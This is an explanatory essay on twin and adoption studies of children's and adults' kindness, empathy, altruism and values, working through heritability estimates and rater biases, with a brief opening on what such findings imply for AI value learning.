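# Twin and Adoption Studies of Prosocial Behavior and Moral Values, and What They Imply for AI

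## Heritability and how twins and adoptees are used to measure it

Twin and adoption studies are the standard tools of behavior genetics, the study of how strongly differences between people are associated with differences in their genes. Researchers compare relatives who share different amounts of DNA or upbringing, and use how similar those relatives are to estimate the influence of each. They have done this for height, blood pressure and depression, and also for traits that most people would attribute to upbringing, such as religiousness and readiness to help strangers.

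Adults' values are fairly stable, and some writers on AI safety find this encouraging because people seem to acquire steady concerns for others largely by learning, and AI systems learn too. Others answer that human learning starts from inherited brain structure and drives, and that a system trained by gradient descent (a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce a measured error) starts with nothing of the kind. Twin and adoption studies are relevant to the inherited part, but they measure something narrower than what the two sides are arguing about. To see how much narrower, one has to know how researchers calculate their estimates.

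"Values" here covers several things that researchers measure separately: empathy (the capacity to feel or understand what others feel); prosocial behavior (acts meant to benefit others, such as helping, sharing and comforting); personal values (broad aims, such as security, achievement or other people's welfare, that people rank by importance); moral judgments; and political and religious attitudes. A result for one of these may not hold for another. For example, a mother's rating of her four-year-old's kindness and a pensioner's answers to a questionnaire on religion both give scores that vary between people, but they measure very different things.

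### Variance, correlation and heritability

If a thousand people fill out a questionnaire on helpfulness, their scores will scatter around a mean. Variance, the usual measure of this scatter, is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance from the mean. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the variance is 100.

A correlation measures how well one score predicts another, on a scale from −1 to 1. In twin research, the two scores come from the two members of a pair. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one twin's score doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that the twins' scores line up perfectly. The correlation is also the share of the trait's variance that the members of a pair have in common, which is the interpretation used most in what follows. For example, a correlation of 0.50 means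 that half of the variance is between pairs and the other half is between twins in the same pair.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this in *Heritability: Five Battles* by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye color would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language exactly as much as it does now. So across the world's population, heritability is high for eye color, middling for height and zero for native language.

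Heritability describes variation within a particular population, so a heritability of 0.40 does not mean that 40% of one person's kindness comes from genes. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) stress in *How to estimate heritability* that an estimate from one sample may not carry over to another place or time. For example, if 40 of the 100 units of variance in the questionnaire scores go with genetic differences, heritability is 0.40. If the same questionnaire were given to tired people in a noisy room, and chance added another 100 units, heritability would drop to 0.20 even though nobody's genes had changed. Byrnes believes, on similar grounds, that height is less heritable in countries where many people are malnourished. A trait that everybody shares contributes nothing to heritability, however much it depends on genes.

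### From twin correlations to A, C and E

Twin researchers divide the variance into three parts. The additive genetic component, A, is the part due to genetic effects that simply add up, so that a given DNA variant shifts the trait by the same amount whatever other variants a person carries. The shared environment, C (for "common"), is the part due to influences that make children raised in the same home alike. The non-shared environment, E, is the part that makes siblings in one home differ. With P for the phenotype, the trait as researchers measure it:

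var(P) = A + C + E

The parts add up like this only if they vary independently. They would not if, for example, children genetically inclined toward kindness also tended to grow up in homes that encourage it. From here on, var(P) is set to 1, so A, C and E are shares of the total variance, and A is the heritability.

E covers all the variation that A and C don't, including the effects of a friend whom only one twin met, an illness, random variation in brain development, and a person's mood on the day of the test. It also includes the effects of genetic differences between identical twins. Byrnes cites an estimate that about 360 new mutations separate the average pair. Measurement error goes into E as well. *Genetic and Environmental Contributions to Facial Morphological Variation*, a twin study that used 3D scans of faces, puts scanning error at 1% and error in placing landmarks on the face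 at 5%, so measurement error accounts for 6 percentage points of every E it reports. Few psychological questionnaires are as precise as a face scanner, so error probably makes up more of E in studies that use them.

The classical twin design studies twins raised together. It compares identical twins, who share practically all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people.

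Take identical twins first. They have the same genes and the same home, so they have the whole of A and the whole of C in common, and whatever separates them is E. The share of variance that they have in common is therefore

r(identical) = A + C

Fraternal twins also grew up in one home, so C enters whole again. Genetically, however, they are ordinary siblings. Each parent passes on a random half of his or her DNA, and the halves that two children receive overlap, on average, by half. If genetic effects simply add up, that overlap gives them half of the additive variance in common:

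r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

That leaves two equations in two unknowns. Subtract the fraternal correlation from the identical one and C cancels, leaving A/2. Doubling gives

A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

Since C is whatever identical twins have in common beyond A, C = r(identical) − A, and putting in the expression for A gives

C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

Finally, the three shares sum to 1, and A and C together make up the identical correlation, so

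E = 1 − r(identical)

Geneticists call these Falconer's equations. Suppose that on the helpfulness questionnaire identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30. Then A is 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, C is (2 × 0.30) − 0.50 = 0.10, and E is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. As a check, half of A plus C is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, the fraternal correlation. In this population, 40% of the variation in helpfulness is associated with genetic differences, 10% with the home that twins share, and 50% with everything else, including measurement error.

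A factor's share of variance can make its effect look smaller than it is. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a C of 0.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.2 points between homes, compared with 6.3 for A and 7.1 for E. These add up to more than 10 because only the variances add. A child in a home one standard deviation above average in whatever fosters helpfulness would score about three points higher than an otherwise similar child in an average home.

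If identical and fraternal twins both correlate at 0.50, sharing more DNA makes no difference to how alike twins are, so A is zero and C is 0.50. If the identical correlation stays at 0.50 and the fraternal correlation is 0.25, half as large, A is 0.50 and C is zero. With a fraternal correlation of 0.20, the formulas give A = 0.60 and C = −0.10, which is impossible because a share of variance can't be negative. The formulas also double any error in the gap between the two correlations, so a fraternal correlation that is off by 0.05 shifts A by 0.10. Small twin studies are therefore very imprecise.

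A negative C can be sampling error, but when it persists it usually indicates non-additive genetic effects, the effects of gene combinations. *Worldwide Well-Being*, a study of life satisfaction and related traits, gives the rule of thumb that a fraternal correlation below half the identical one indicates such effects. This is because fraternal twins share about half of the variants that differ between people but only about a quarter of the pairs of variants, while identical twins share every combination. Researchers who see this pattern typically replace C in the model with a non-additive component, D. They cannot estimate C and D together, because two correlations are too few to estimate that many unknowns. Hussain (2025), in *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies*, argues that the design also cannot reliably separate A from D, though it can approximate their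 sum. Geneticists call that sum broad-sense heritability, and A alone narrow-sense heritability.

The twin method also assumes that identical twins are not more similar than fraternal twins merely because people treat them more alike, and that parents do not resemble each other on the trait.

### What an adoptee's resemblances show

In ordinary families, children get both their genes and their upbringing from the same parents. Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, gives the example of depressed mothers whose children grow up to be depressed. This pattern does not show that living with a depressed mother causes depression, because the genes the children inherited from her might have made them just as depressed in another home. Similarly, when kind parents have kind children, the resemblance does not show that the upbringing made the children kind.

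Adoption separates the influence of genes from that of the home. A child who leaves the birth family early shares genes with the biological parents and a home with the adoptive parents. Any resemblance to biological parents who did not raise the child is therefore likely genetic, while any resemblance to adoptive parents, who are no more genetically similar to the child than strangers are, likely comes from the home.

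The reasoning behind the twin formulas also applies to adoption studies. Two unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive home share C but none of A, so their correlation estimates C directly. A parent and a biological child who never lived together share half of A and none of C. With the values from the questionnaire example (A = 0.40, C = 0.10), the correlation should be 0.10 for unrelated adoptive siblings, 0.20 for an adoptee and a biological parent, and 0.30 for ordinary siblings who grow up together, the same as for fraternal twins. Adoption data could contradict these predictions, so they provide a separate test of the twin estimates.

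An adoptee's resemblance to an adoptive parent measures something narrower than C. C includes anything that makes children in one home alike, such as their school, their neighborhood, and their influence on each other. The resemblance reflects only the effect of the parent's own trait on the child's. Adoptees might therefore not resemble their adoptive parents in kindness even if the home as a whole affected how kind they were.

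Adoptive siblings are genetically unrelated, so shared gene combinations cannot distort the estimate of C. But in adoption studies, a child's resemblance to the biological mother may partly reflect the prenatal environment she provided, and agencies may place children in homes that resemble the ones they came from.

The designs give different estimates, at least for personality. *Heritability of personality* (2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 62 independent results from more than 100,000 people, found an average heritability of 0.40. The average was 0.47 in twin studies and only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Non-additive genetic effects would produce such a gap, because identical twins share all of them while parents and children share few. Byrnes thinks these effects are very important for personality. The gap would also appear if twin studies overestimated heritability for some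 other reason.

### The general benchmark

Turkheimer's *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000) summarized decades of such results in three "laws." The first is "All human behavioral traits are heritable." The second is that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do. The third is that genes and families together leave a substantial portion of the variation in complex behavioral traits unexplained. In the notation above, A is never zero, C is smaller than A, and E is large.

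Turkheimer did not regard this as a victory for nature over nurture. He argues that genes look more important partly because twins make their total effect unusually easy to measure. Identical twins are exactly twice as similar genetically as fraternal twins, so researchers can estimate the total contribution of genes while knowing almost nothing about how any gene acts. They have no equivalent for environments. Turkheimer imagines a world with occasional "identical environmental twins," whose experiences match moment by moment, and others who share a random half of their experiences. Researchers in that world could measure the total effect of the environment just as precisely, while knowing just as little about how any experience acts.

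A small C is weaker evidence against parental influence than it may seem, because C counts only influences that make siblings more alike. If a divorce makes one child cautious and the other reckless, its effect lands in E even though both children lived through it. A review by Turkheimer and Mary Waldron found that measured differences between siblings' environments explain little of E. Across 43 studies, the median share of variance that those differences explained was under 2%, while twin studies assign roughly 50% to E. Turkheimer concluded that environments matter, but in ways too unsystematic to produce consistent effects across people. He has since complained, in *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*, that hereditarian readers react to the headline "everything is heritable" and skip the rest.

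Fifteen years after the laws were published, *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) in a sense tested them. It gathered virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012: 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, from eye structure to social attitudes. In *The Heritability of Everything*, Turkheimer (2015) wrote that he had not believed the abstract when he read it, and he remained ambivalent about the result. The studies covered about 14.6 million twin pairs, but the same pairs often appear many times, and the estimate falls to about 2.2 million after allowing for studies that report on several traits. The samples came from 39 countries, but a third of the studies used American twins, while Asia supplied 5%, South America 0.5% and Africa 0.2%.

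Across all traits, the studies reported an average heritability of 0.49 and an average shared-environment component of 0.17. No trait had an average heritability of zero. The average twin correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which under Falconer's equations give a heritability of 0.60 and a shared-environment component of only 0.04.

Polderman and colleagues trace the discrepancy to how researchers choose their models. For example, two studies of a trait with a true C of zero might both find an identical correlation of 0.50, while by chance one finds a fraternal correlation of 0.30 and the other 0.20. The average fraternal correlation is 0.25, which correctly gives A = 0.50 and C = 0. But if the studies are analyzed separately, the researchers with 0.30 report a heritability of 0.40 and a C of 0.10. Those with 0.20 would get a negative C, so they drop it,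 fit a model with non-additive effects, and report a heritability of 0.50 and a C of zero. The two reports average to a heritability of 0.45 and a C of 0.05. Because researchers keep the chance errors that raise C and drop C when errors make it negative, published heritabilities come out somewhat low and published shared-environment figures somewhat high. A small C in a single twin study may therefore be due to chance.

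For 69% of traits, the data were compatible with a correlation between identical twins exactly twice that between fraternal twins. This is the pattern expected if all resemblance between twins came from additive genetic effects, though finding it does not prove that explanation. Heritability also clustered by type of trait. It was highest for eye traits and lowest for three groups, including one labeled Social Values. The table applies Falconer's equations to the study's average correlations for the groups closest to prosocial behavior and moral values.

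| Group of traits in Polderman and colleagues | r(identical) | r(fraternal) | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| Social interactions | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Personality fits Turkheimer's law about families almost perfectly. Social values seem to be an exception, with the shared environment accounting for twice as much variation as genes. The reported estimates also suggest a large shared environment effect, with an average C of 0.27 for social values, among the highest of any group. Polderman and colleagues list religion and spirituality, along with education and conduct disorders, as traits whose twin correlations suggest that the shared environment contributes substantially.

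The row for social values, however, rests on only 120 identical-twin correlations and 45 fraternal ones, out of the many thousands in the database, and the fraternal average has a standard error of 0.06. Because the equation doubles the gap between the identical and fraternal averages, the uncertainty on A is about 0.14 in either direction, so a true heritability of 0.40 or one close to zero would not be surprising. The row also combines children with adults, and religious belief with whatever else the database classified as social values. Across all traits, twins' resemblance falls after adolescence, and C falls with it, so a figure that pools ages can overstate how much the childhood home still affects an adult's values.

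## Twin studies of children's kindness and empathy as rated by adults

Researchers who want to know how kind a four-year-old is usually ask the child's mother. She has seen far more of the child than any observer could, and questionnaires are cheap enough to send to thousands of families. But the twin correlations are then correlations between her ratings, which depend on her as well as on her children.

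One common measure is the prosocial scale of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire. The rater marks each of five statements about the child, such as "Often volunteers to help others," as not true (0), somewhat true (1) or certainly true (2), giving a total from 0 to 10.

### Ratings from four countries

Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, used this scale in South Korea in what they believed was the first twin study of prosocial behavior outside the West. Interviewers telephoned the mothers of 514 pairs of twins aged 2 to 9, 138 identical and 376 fraternal. The mothers' ratings correlated at 0.61 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins.

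In a model with all three components, A was 0.42, C was 0.17 and E was 0.41. Hur and Rushton found that removing A made the model fit the data significantly worse but removing C did not, so they reported a model with only A and E, in which A is 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.64) and E is 0.45. A is higher in this model because most of the resemblance previously attributed to C is now attributed to A. The sample was too small to reliably distinguish a C of 0.17 from zero.

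The estimate also averages over ages at which heritability may differ. Fraternal twins correlated at 0.36 among two-year-olds and at 0.03 among seven- to nine-year-olds, while identical twins correlated at 0.63 in both groups. Applying Falconer's equations to the older children's correlations gives a heritability of 1.20, which is impossible because heritability cannot exceed 1. This could be chance, since only 94 pairs were that old. Non-additive genetic effects would also inflate the figure, as would a tendency of mothers to exaggerate the differences between their twins.

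In the United States, *Positive affect* (Wang and Saudino, 2015) asked one parent, nearly always the mother, about 304 same-sex twin pairs at age 3, using 11 statements about fairness, sharing, comforting and similar behavior. Scores correlated at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.44 for fraternal twins, which suggests some influence of shared environment. The model's estimate of that influence (C) was 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.42.

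*Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* (van der Meulen, Wierenga and colleagues, 2020) used parents' ratings of 243 same-sex twin pairs aged 7 to 9 in the Netherlands, averaging the two parents' answers where both replied. Prosocial behavior correlated at 0.37 for identical twins and 0.08 for fraternal twins. The fitted model gave an A of 0.45 and a C of zero. Those values imply correlations of 0.45 for identical twins and about 0.23 for fraternal twins, both higher than the observed ones, so the estimate of A is, if anything, too high.

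By far the largest sample comes from the Twins Early Development Study (TEDS), which follows twins born in England and Wales. In *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (2006), Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin analyzed ratings of 9,424 pairs. Parents' ratings gave an A of 0.32 at age 2 and 0.61 at age 7, when C was only 0.03.

| Source | Pairs | Age | Rater | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
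| Hur and Rushton | 514 | 2–9 | Mother | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Wang and Saudino | 304 | 3 | One parent | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| van der Meulen and colleagues | 243 | 7–9 | Both parents, averaged | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* | 9,424 | 7 | One parent | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Heritability is around one half in all four samples, although the children, languages and questions differ. Much of E is probably measurement error. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the share of variation in total scores that the questions measure consistently, was 0.66 for the Korean scale. Up to about a third of the variance could therefore be error from asking only five questions, and this error counts mostly toward E because it mostly differs between twins.

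### Five facets of prosociality and one common factor

A single score hides the question of whether children who share are also the ones who help and comfort. Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, investigated this in the Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins, which recruited Hebrew-speaking families with twins born in 2004 and 2005. When the twins were 7, the mothers of 183 pairs answered 21 questions about each child. The researchers arranged the questions on a map, with questions close together if mothers tended to answer them alike, and identified five clusters:

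- empathic concern, or reactions to other people's distress ("Comforts a child who is crying or upset")
- sharing
- helping
- social concern, which covers making others feel better and improving relationships
- kindness, a positive outlook on others that includes pleasure in their happiness

They left the 18 opposite-sex pairs out of the genetic analysis, which therefore used 57 identical and 108 fraternal pairs.

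| Facet | r(identical) | r(fraternal) | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Social concern | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kindness | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Helping | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Empathic concern | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 |

Kindness is the exception, with a substantial effect of shared environment (C). Knafo-Noam and colleagues suggest looking at family-wide factors, such as religiosity or income, but did not test any. The kindness scale has only three questions, and the confidence interval for its C runs from 0.08 to 0.56.

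All five facets correlated with one another, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.57. The researchers therefore fitted a model with one underlying factor, a general prosocial tendency that raises or lowers all five scores, plus influences specific to each facet. They estimated that 69% of the variation in the general factor was genetic and the rest came from non-shared environment.

The general factor explains between 25% and 58% of the variance in each facet, with sharing at the top of that range. Multiplying 0.58 by the factor's heritability of 0.69 gives 0.40, so genetic influences that act through the general factor account for 40% of the variation in sharing. Genetic influences specific to sharing account for another 27%, which brings its heritability to 0.67. Shyness is one possible example of an influence specific to one facet, since it may keep a child from stepping in to help without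 making the child any less sympathetic.

Knafo-Noam and colleagues deliberately used only mothers' reports so that every facet would have the same source of error. But a mother who thinks of one twin as "the nice one" will tend to rate that twin higher on everything, which would also look like a general factor. The traits were less closely related in the Dutch parents' ratings. Van der Meulen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.30 between prosocial behavior and empathy, and a genetic correlation of 0.25, meaning that the genetic influences on the two overlapped only slightly. However, their method of sorting the questions into scales favors scales that are weakly related to each other, so some of the separation comes from the method.

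### Feeling with others and understanding what they feel

Psychologists distinguish emotional empathy (sharing what someone else feels) from cognitive empathy (working out what they feel). A skilled con man may have a lot of cognitive empathy but very little emotional empathy.

Knafo and Uzefovsky pooled the twin studies of empathy in a 2013 meta-analysis, which Ben-Israel, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) summarize in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*. Across all measures, heritability was 0.35, the effect of the shared environment was negligible, and the effect of the nonshared environment (E) was 0.63. Analyzed separately, emotional empathy had a heritability of 0.30 and cognitive empathy 0.26. Only cognitive empathy showed an effect of the shared environment, at 0.17.

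That analysis had few studies to draw on; Ben-Israel and colleagues knew of only eight twin studies of empathy by 2015. A larger meta-analysis, *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020), supersedes the earlier figures. It estimated heritability at 0.48 for emotional empathy (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.51) and 0.27 for cognitive empathy (0.18 to 0.36), a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 4 in the earlier analysis. The shared environment again mattered for cognitive empathy, with a C of 0.12 when researchers tested ability directly instead of using questionnaires.

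The difference makes some sense, because families can teach children to name and interpret emotions. But the two types of empathy also tend to be measured differently. Researchers can test emotion recognition with right and wrong answers, while for shared feeling they depend more on questionnaires. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested 172 of the Israeli twin pairs at age 7 on recognizing emotions from faces and voices, and identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins. Mothers' ratings of empathic concern in the same cohort gave a heritability of 0.76. These two results can't show whether the type of empathy or the type of measure explains more of the gap.

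### How one rater shapes the estimates

Some parents rate generously and others strictly. A generous mother gives both of her twins higher ratings, which makes them look more alike whether they are identical or fraternal, so her generosity shows up as shared environment in the twin model.

In the questionnaire example from the previous section, identical twins correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, which gave A = 0.40 and C = 0.10. Suppose that differences in how generously parents rate their children add 25 units of variance, shared by both twins, to the original 100. The identical correlation becomes (50 + 25)/125 = 0.60, and the fraternal correlation becomes (30 + 25)/125 = 0.44. Falconer's equations now give A = 0.32 and C = 0.28. C has almost tripled, although nothing about the children or their homes has changed.

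Parents can also distort ratings in the opposite direction by judging each twin against the other, which behavior geneticists call a contrast effect. If one twin is very helpful, an ordinarily helpful sibling may seem selfish by comparison. Suppose that in the same example, without the generosity, a parent lowers each twin's score by a tenth of the co-twin's score (measured from the average). The identical correlation falls from 0.50 to about 0.34, and the fraternal correlation from 0.30 to about 0.11. A rises to 0.45 and C becomes −0.12. The Korean and Dutch ratings and four of the five Israeli facets show this pattern, with fraternal twins correlating at less than half the identical figure.

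Non-additive genetic effects produce the same pattern, and Knafo-Noam and colleagues found that a model with such effects fit the data on helping and empathic concern better. But a contrast effect also shrinks the scores of similar twins more than those of dissimilar twins, so identical twins should vary less than fraternal twins (in the example, a variance of 91 against 95). Hur and Rushton found no such difference in Korea and concluded that the mothers had not distorted the results. They added that the mothers were not certain at the time whether their twins were identical. The variance check is weak because a variance estimated from 138 identical pairs is uncertain by about a tenth, which is more than the gap in the example.

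Comparing two parents' ratings of the same child is more informative. Dutch mothers and fathers agreed only moderately about their children, with correlations of roughly 0.50 for prosocial behavior and 0.40 for empathy. Suppose each parent's empathy rating combined what both parents can see with private errors that are independent for each twin. What both parents see would then account for 40% of the variance in one parent's ratings and 57% of the variance in the two parents' average, so even identical twins' averaged scores could not correlate above 0.57. They correlated at 0.75. The part of a parent's ratings that the other parent doesn't share must therefore be correlated between twins, either because the parent has a general rating habit or because the parent sees a side of both children that the other parent misses. For prosocial behavior, identical twins correlated at only 0.37, which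 is below the limit given by the same calculation.

Parents and children also disagree sometimes. *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales* sorted families into four groups by their answers to the five prosocial statements. In the largest group, parent and child both described the child as highly prosocial. In two others they disagreed, with the parent giving the higher rating in one and the child in the other.

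Teachers' ratings offer a partial check on parents' ratings, because teachers don't share the parents' history with the twins. In TEDS, teachers' ratings of prosocial behavior at age 7 largely confirmed the high heritability and weak shared environment found in parents' ratings. *The etiology of behavior problems in 7-year-old twins* (Saudino, Ronald and Plomin, 2005) compared ratings of behavior problems by parents, by one teacher for both twins, and by a different teacher for each twin. Using different teachers prevents one adult's rating habits from making the twins look alike. All three kinds of rating showed substantial genetic influence and negligible shared environment.

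American data are less clear. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, parents' ratings of total behavior problems correlated at 0.74 for identical twins and 0.47 for fraternal twins, which implies a C of 0.20. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®* attributes this to the shared family environment "and/or rater effects," and teachers' ratings showed no shared environment effect. Parents' rating habits may have created the apparent effect, or the home may affect how children behave at home but not at school.

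Wang and Saudino could use their own data to test whether mothers rated their children too favorably. A mother with a general positive bias should rate both twins as cheerful, kind, and free of anxiety and depression, so shared environment should link all three traits. It linked cheerfulness to kindness and to low anxiety and depression, but the link between kindness and low anxiety and depression was entirely genetic. Such a bias is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

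### Harsh and warm parenting

Children with warmer, less harsh parents tend to be kinder. Parenting might cause the difference, but a difficult child may also make parents harsher. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior*, tried to separate these explanations using 9,319 twin pairs from TEDS. Parents rated each twin's prosocial behavior at ages 3, 4 and 7, and teachers rated it at 7. Parents also described their feelings toward each twin and how they disciplined each one. Knafo and Plomin combined positive feelings and non-coercive discipline into a score for parental positivity, and negative feelings and punitive discipline into a score for negativity.

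Since parents described their treatment of each twin separately, researchers can analyze "how harshly this child's parent treats him" as they would any trait of the child. The twin method then extends from one trait to the link between two. Instead of correlating one twin's kindness with the co-twin's kindness, researchers correlate the parent's harshness toward one twin with the *other* twin's kindness. With a, c and e for the parts of the correlation that come from genetic, shared and non-shared influences on both traits:

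r(same child) = a + c + e

r(across identical twins) = a + c

r(across fraternal twins) = a/2 + c

The calculation is the same as for a single trait, so a is twice the difference between the identical and fraternal cross-twin correlations. In Wang and Saudino's data, for example, cheerfulness and prosocial behavior correlated at 0.29 within the same child and at 0.22 across twins, in both identical and fraternal pairs. So a is zero, c is 0.22 and e is 0.07, and shared environment accounts for about three quarters of the link. The estimate from their fitted model was 79%.

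In TEDS, genetic factors accounted for most of the link between parental negativity and less prosocial behavior, while shared environment accounted for most of the link between parental positivity and more prosocial behavior. Both patterns held within each age and from one age to the next.

The genetic link suggests that children's own behavior partly provokes harshness. Identical and fraternal twins both have the same two parents, so the parents' tempers can't explain why harshness toward one twin predicts the other's behavior better in identical pairs. Identical twins' greater genetic similarity can explain it if children who are less cooperative for genetic reasons provoke more anger. Harshness could still do harm, because the twin model counts the whole sequence as genetic when a child's inherited temperament provokes shouting and the shouting makes the child less kind. Knafo-Noam and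 colleagues make the same point about parenting in general.

The shared-environment link for warmth could mean that affectionate homes make children kinder, but it has other possible explanations. Warm parents may pass on genes that incline children to kindness. Those genes would raise the average kindness of a fraternal pair as much as that of an identical pair, so their effect would appear in the model as shared environment. A parent with a rosy view of the family might also overstate both her own warmth and her children's kindness. Children's accounts of parenting can differ from their parents'. *Etiological Influences on Perceptions of Parenting*, which covers 6,417 TEDS pairs at ages 9, 12 and 14, found a correlation of only about 0.45 between parents' and children's reports of negative parenting.

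Whatever explains the link with warmth, shared environment can contribute only weakly to it by age 7, at least in parents' ratings. A correlation that arises through shared environment cannot exceed the square root of C for either trait. C for prosocial behavior was 0.03 at that age, so the limit is about 0.17. At age 2, C was 0.47 and the limit was 0.69, so a warm home could have mattered much more.

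## Twin studies of adults' altruism, values and moral and political attitudes

Adult twins can rate themselves, so a single lenient rater no longer raises both twins' scores. But self-ratings depend on how people see themselves, and twins may also have similar answering habits. If a tendency to describe oneself in flattering terms is partly genetic, identical twins will be more alike in this tendency than fraternal twins, and the twin model will count this extra similarity as genetic influence on kindness.

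### Altruism

The best-known early study is *Altruism and Aggression* (1986), by Rushton, Fulker and colleagues. They sent questionnaires to adults on a volunteer twin register at the University of London and got answers from 573 pairs. One questionnaire asked how often people had done things such as giving money to charity or donating blood. Others measured empathy and nurturance (a readiness to look after people). The table gives the correlations for 296 identical pairs and 179 same-sex fraternal pairs.

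| Questionnaire | r(identical) | r(fraternal) | Twice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Empathy | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Nurturance | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The last column is the heritability from Falconer's equations, and all three figures are too high. Heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins, which is 0.54 for empathy. Sampling error could explain the excess, since a correlation of 0.20 from 179 pairs has a standard error of about 0.07. Rushton and colleagues also fitted a model that keeps heritability within this limit, and estimated A at about 0.50 for each scale, C at almost zero and E at about 0.50. Correcting for the questionnaires' unreliability raised A to about 0.60.

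In Rushton's second study, *Genetic and environmental contributions to pro-social attitudes* (2004), 174 identical and 148 fraternal pairs responded to 22 statements about social responsibility, including some on dependability and cheating on taxes. The estimates were 0.42 for A, 0.23 for C and 0.35 for E. Shared environment could matter more here because the statements are about what people think is right, while the 1986 altruism scale was about what they had done. The higher C could also be chance, since its standard error is about 0.13 with samples of this size.

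Other researchers have found no genetic influence on altruism. Ando and Kawamoto (2021), in *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*, cite a 2001 study of adults by Krueger, Hicks and McGue in which shared and non-shared environment accounted for all the differences. Ando and Kawamoto suggest that results may conflict partly because researchers ask about different recipients. Helping a brother, a friend and a stranger might have different causes, and evolutionary theory gives some reason to expect this. Helping relatives can spread a person's own genes, helping friends can lead them to return the favor, and helping strangers can earn the person a good reputation.

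They tested this on 461 pairs from the Keio Twin Study in Japan, 327 identical and 134 fraternal, with an average age of 31. The twins reported how often they had done 21 things, seven for each type of recipient:

- for family, such as supporting a relative who was unwell
- for friends and acquaintances, such as listening to their troubles
- for strangers, such as lifting someone's luggage onto a train rack

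Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all three scales. When Ando and Kawamoto analyzed each scale separately, the estimated effect of shared environment was small and its confidence interval included zero. They then fitted a model with one general altruism factor underlying all three scales, like the one Knafo-Noam and colleagues fitted to Israeli mothers' ratings. Genetic differences accounted for 51% of the variation in this factor and non-shared environment for the rest. Shared environment had a significant effect only on altruism toward strangers, in addition to the effect of the general factor. Perhaps families differ more in whether they teach children to help strangers than in whether they teach them to help family members. The evidence is thin, though, because the effect was significant only in the combined model.

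A scale of how often people help also measures their opportunities to help. People who rarely take trains rarely get the chance to lift a stranger's luggage, however kind they are. This may explain part of the scale's overlap with personality, since outgoing people meet more friends and strangers who need something. Genetic influences on extraversion affected all three kinds of altruism, accounting for about 14% of the variance in altruism toward friends, 12% toward strangers and 4% toward family (calculated by squaring the model's loadings). Genetic influences on agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, overlapped only with altruism toward friends.

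Ando and Kawamoto also found genetic influences on altruism that were unrelated to the five personality traits they measured. They interpret this as evidence that altruism has evolutionary roots of its own. A simpler explanation is that five broad traits, measured by 60 questions, don't capture all the heritable differences in how people behave.

A sense of duty is even further removed from behavior. Lewis (2011), in *Origins and structure of social and political attitudes*, analyzed American twins' sense of obligation about other people's welfare, their work and their civic duties. In women, a single heritable factor influenced all three. Men also had a common factor, but Lewis could not tell whether it came from genes or from the shared home. This happens when the correlations for identical and fraternal twins are too similar, given the sample size, to separate the two explanations. The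 result doesn't show that men's sense of obligation is less heritable than women's.

### Personal values

*Human Values Across the Lifespan* calls Shalom Schwartz's theory the predominant one in psychological research on personal values. Schwartz distinguishes ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The ten fall into four groups along two dimensions, which *Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* summarizes. Openness to change (independence and novelty) is opposed to conservation (conformity, tradition and security), and self-transcendence (concern for other people's welfare) to self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance).

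The circle matters for measurement because almost everyone rates almost every value as important. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from their ratings of each value. This removes some of the effect of a habit of rating everything highly, so a high score for self-transcendence means that someone ranks other people's welfare above other goals.

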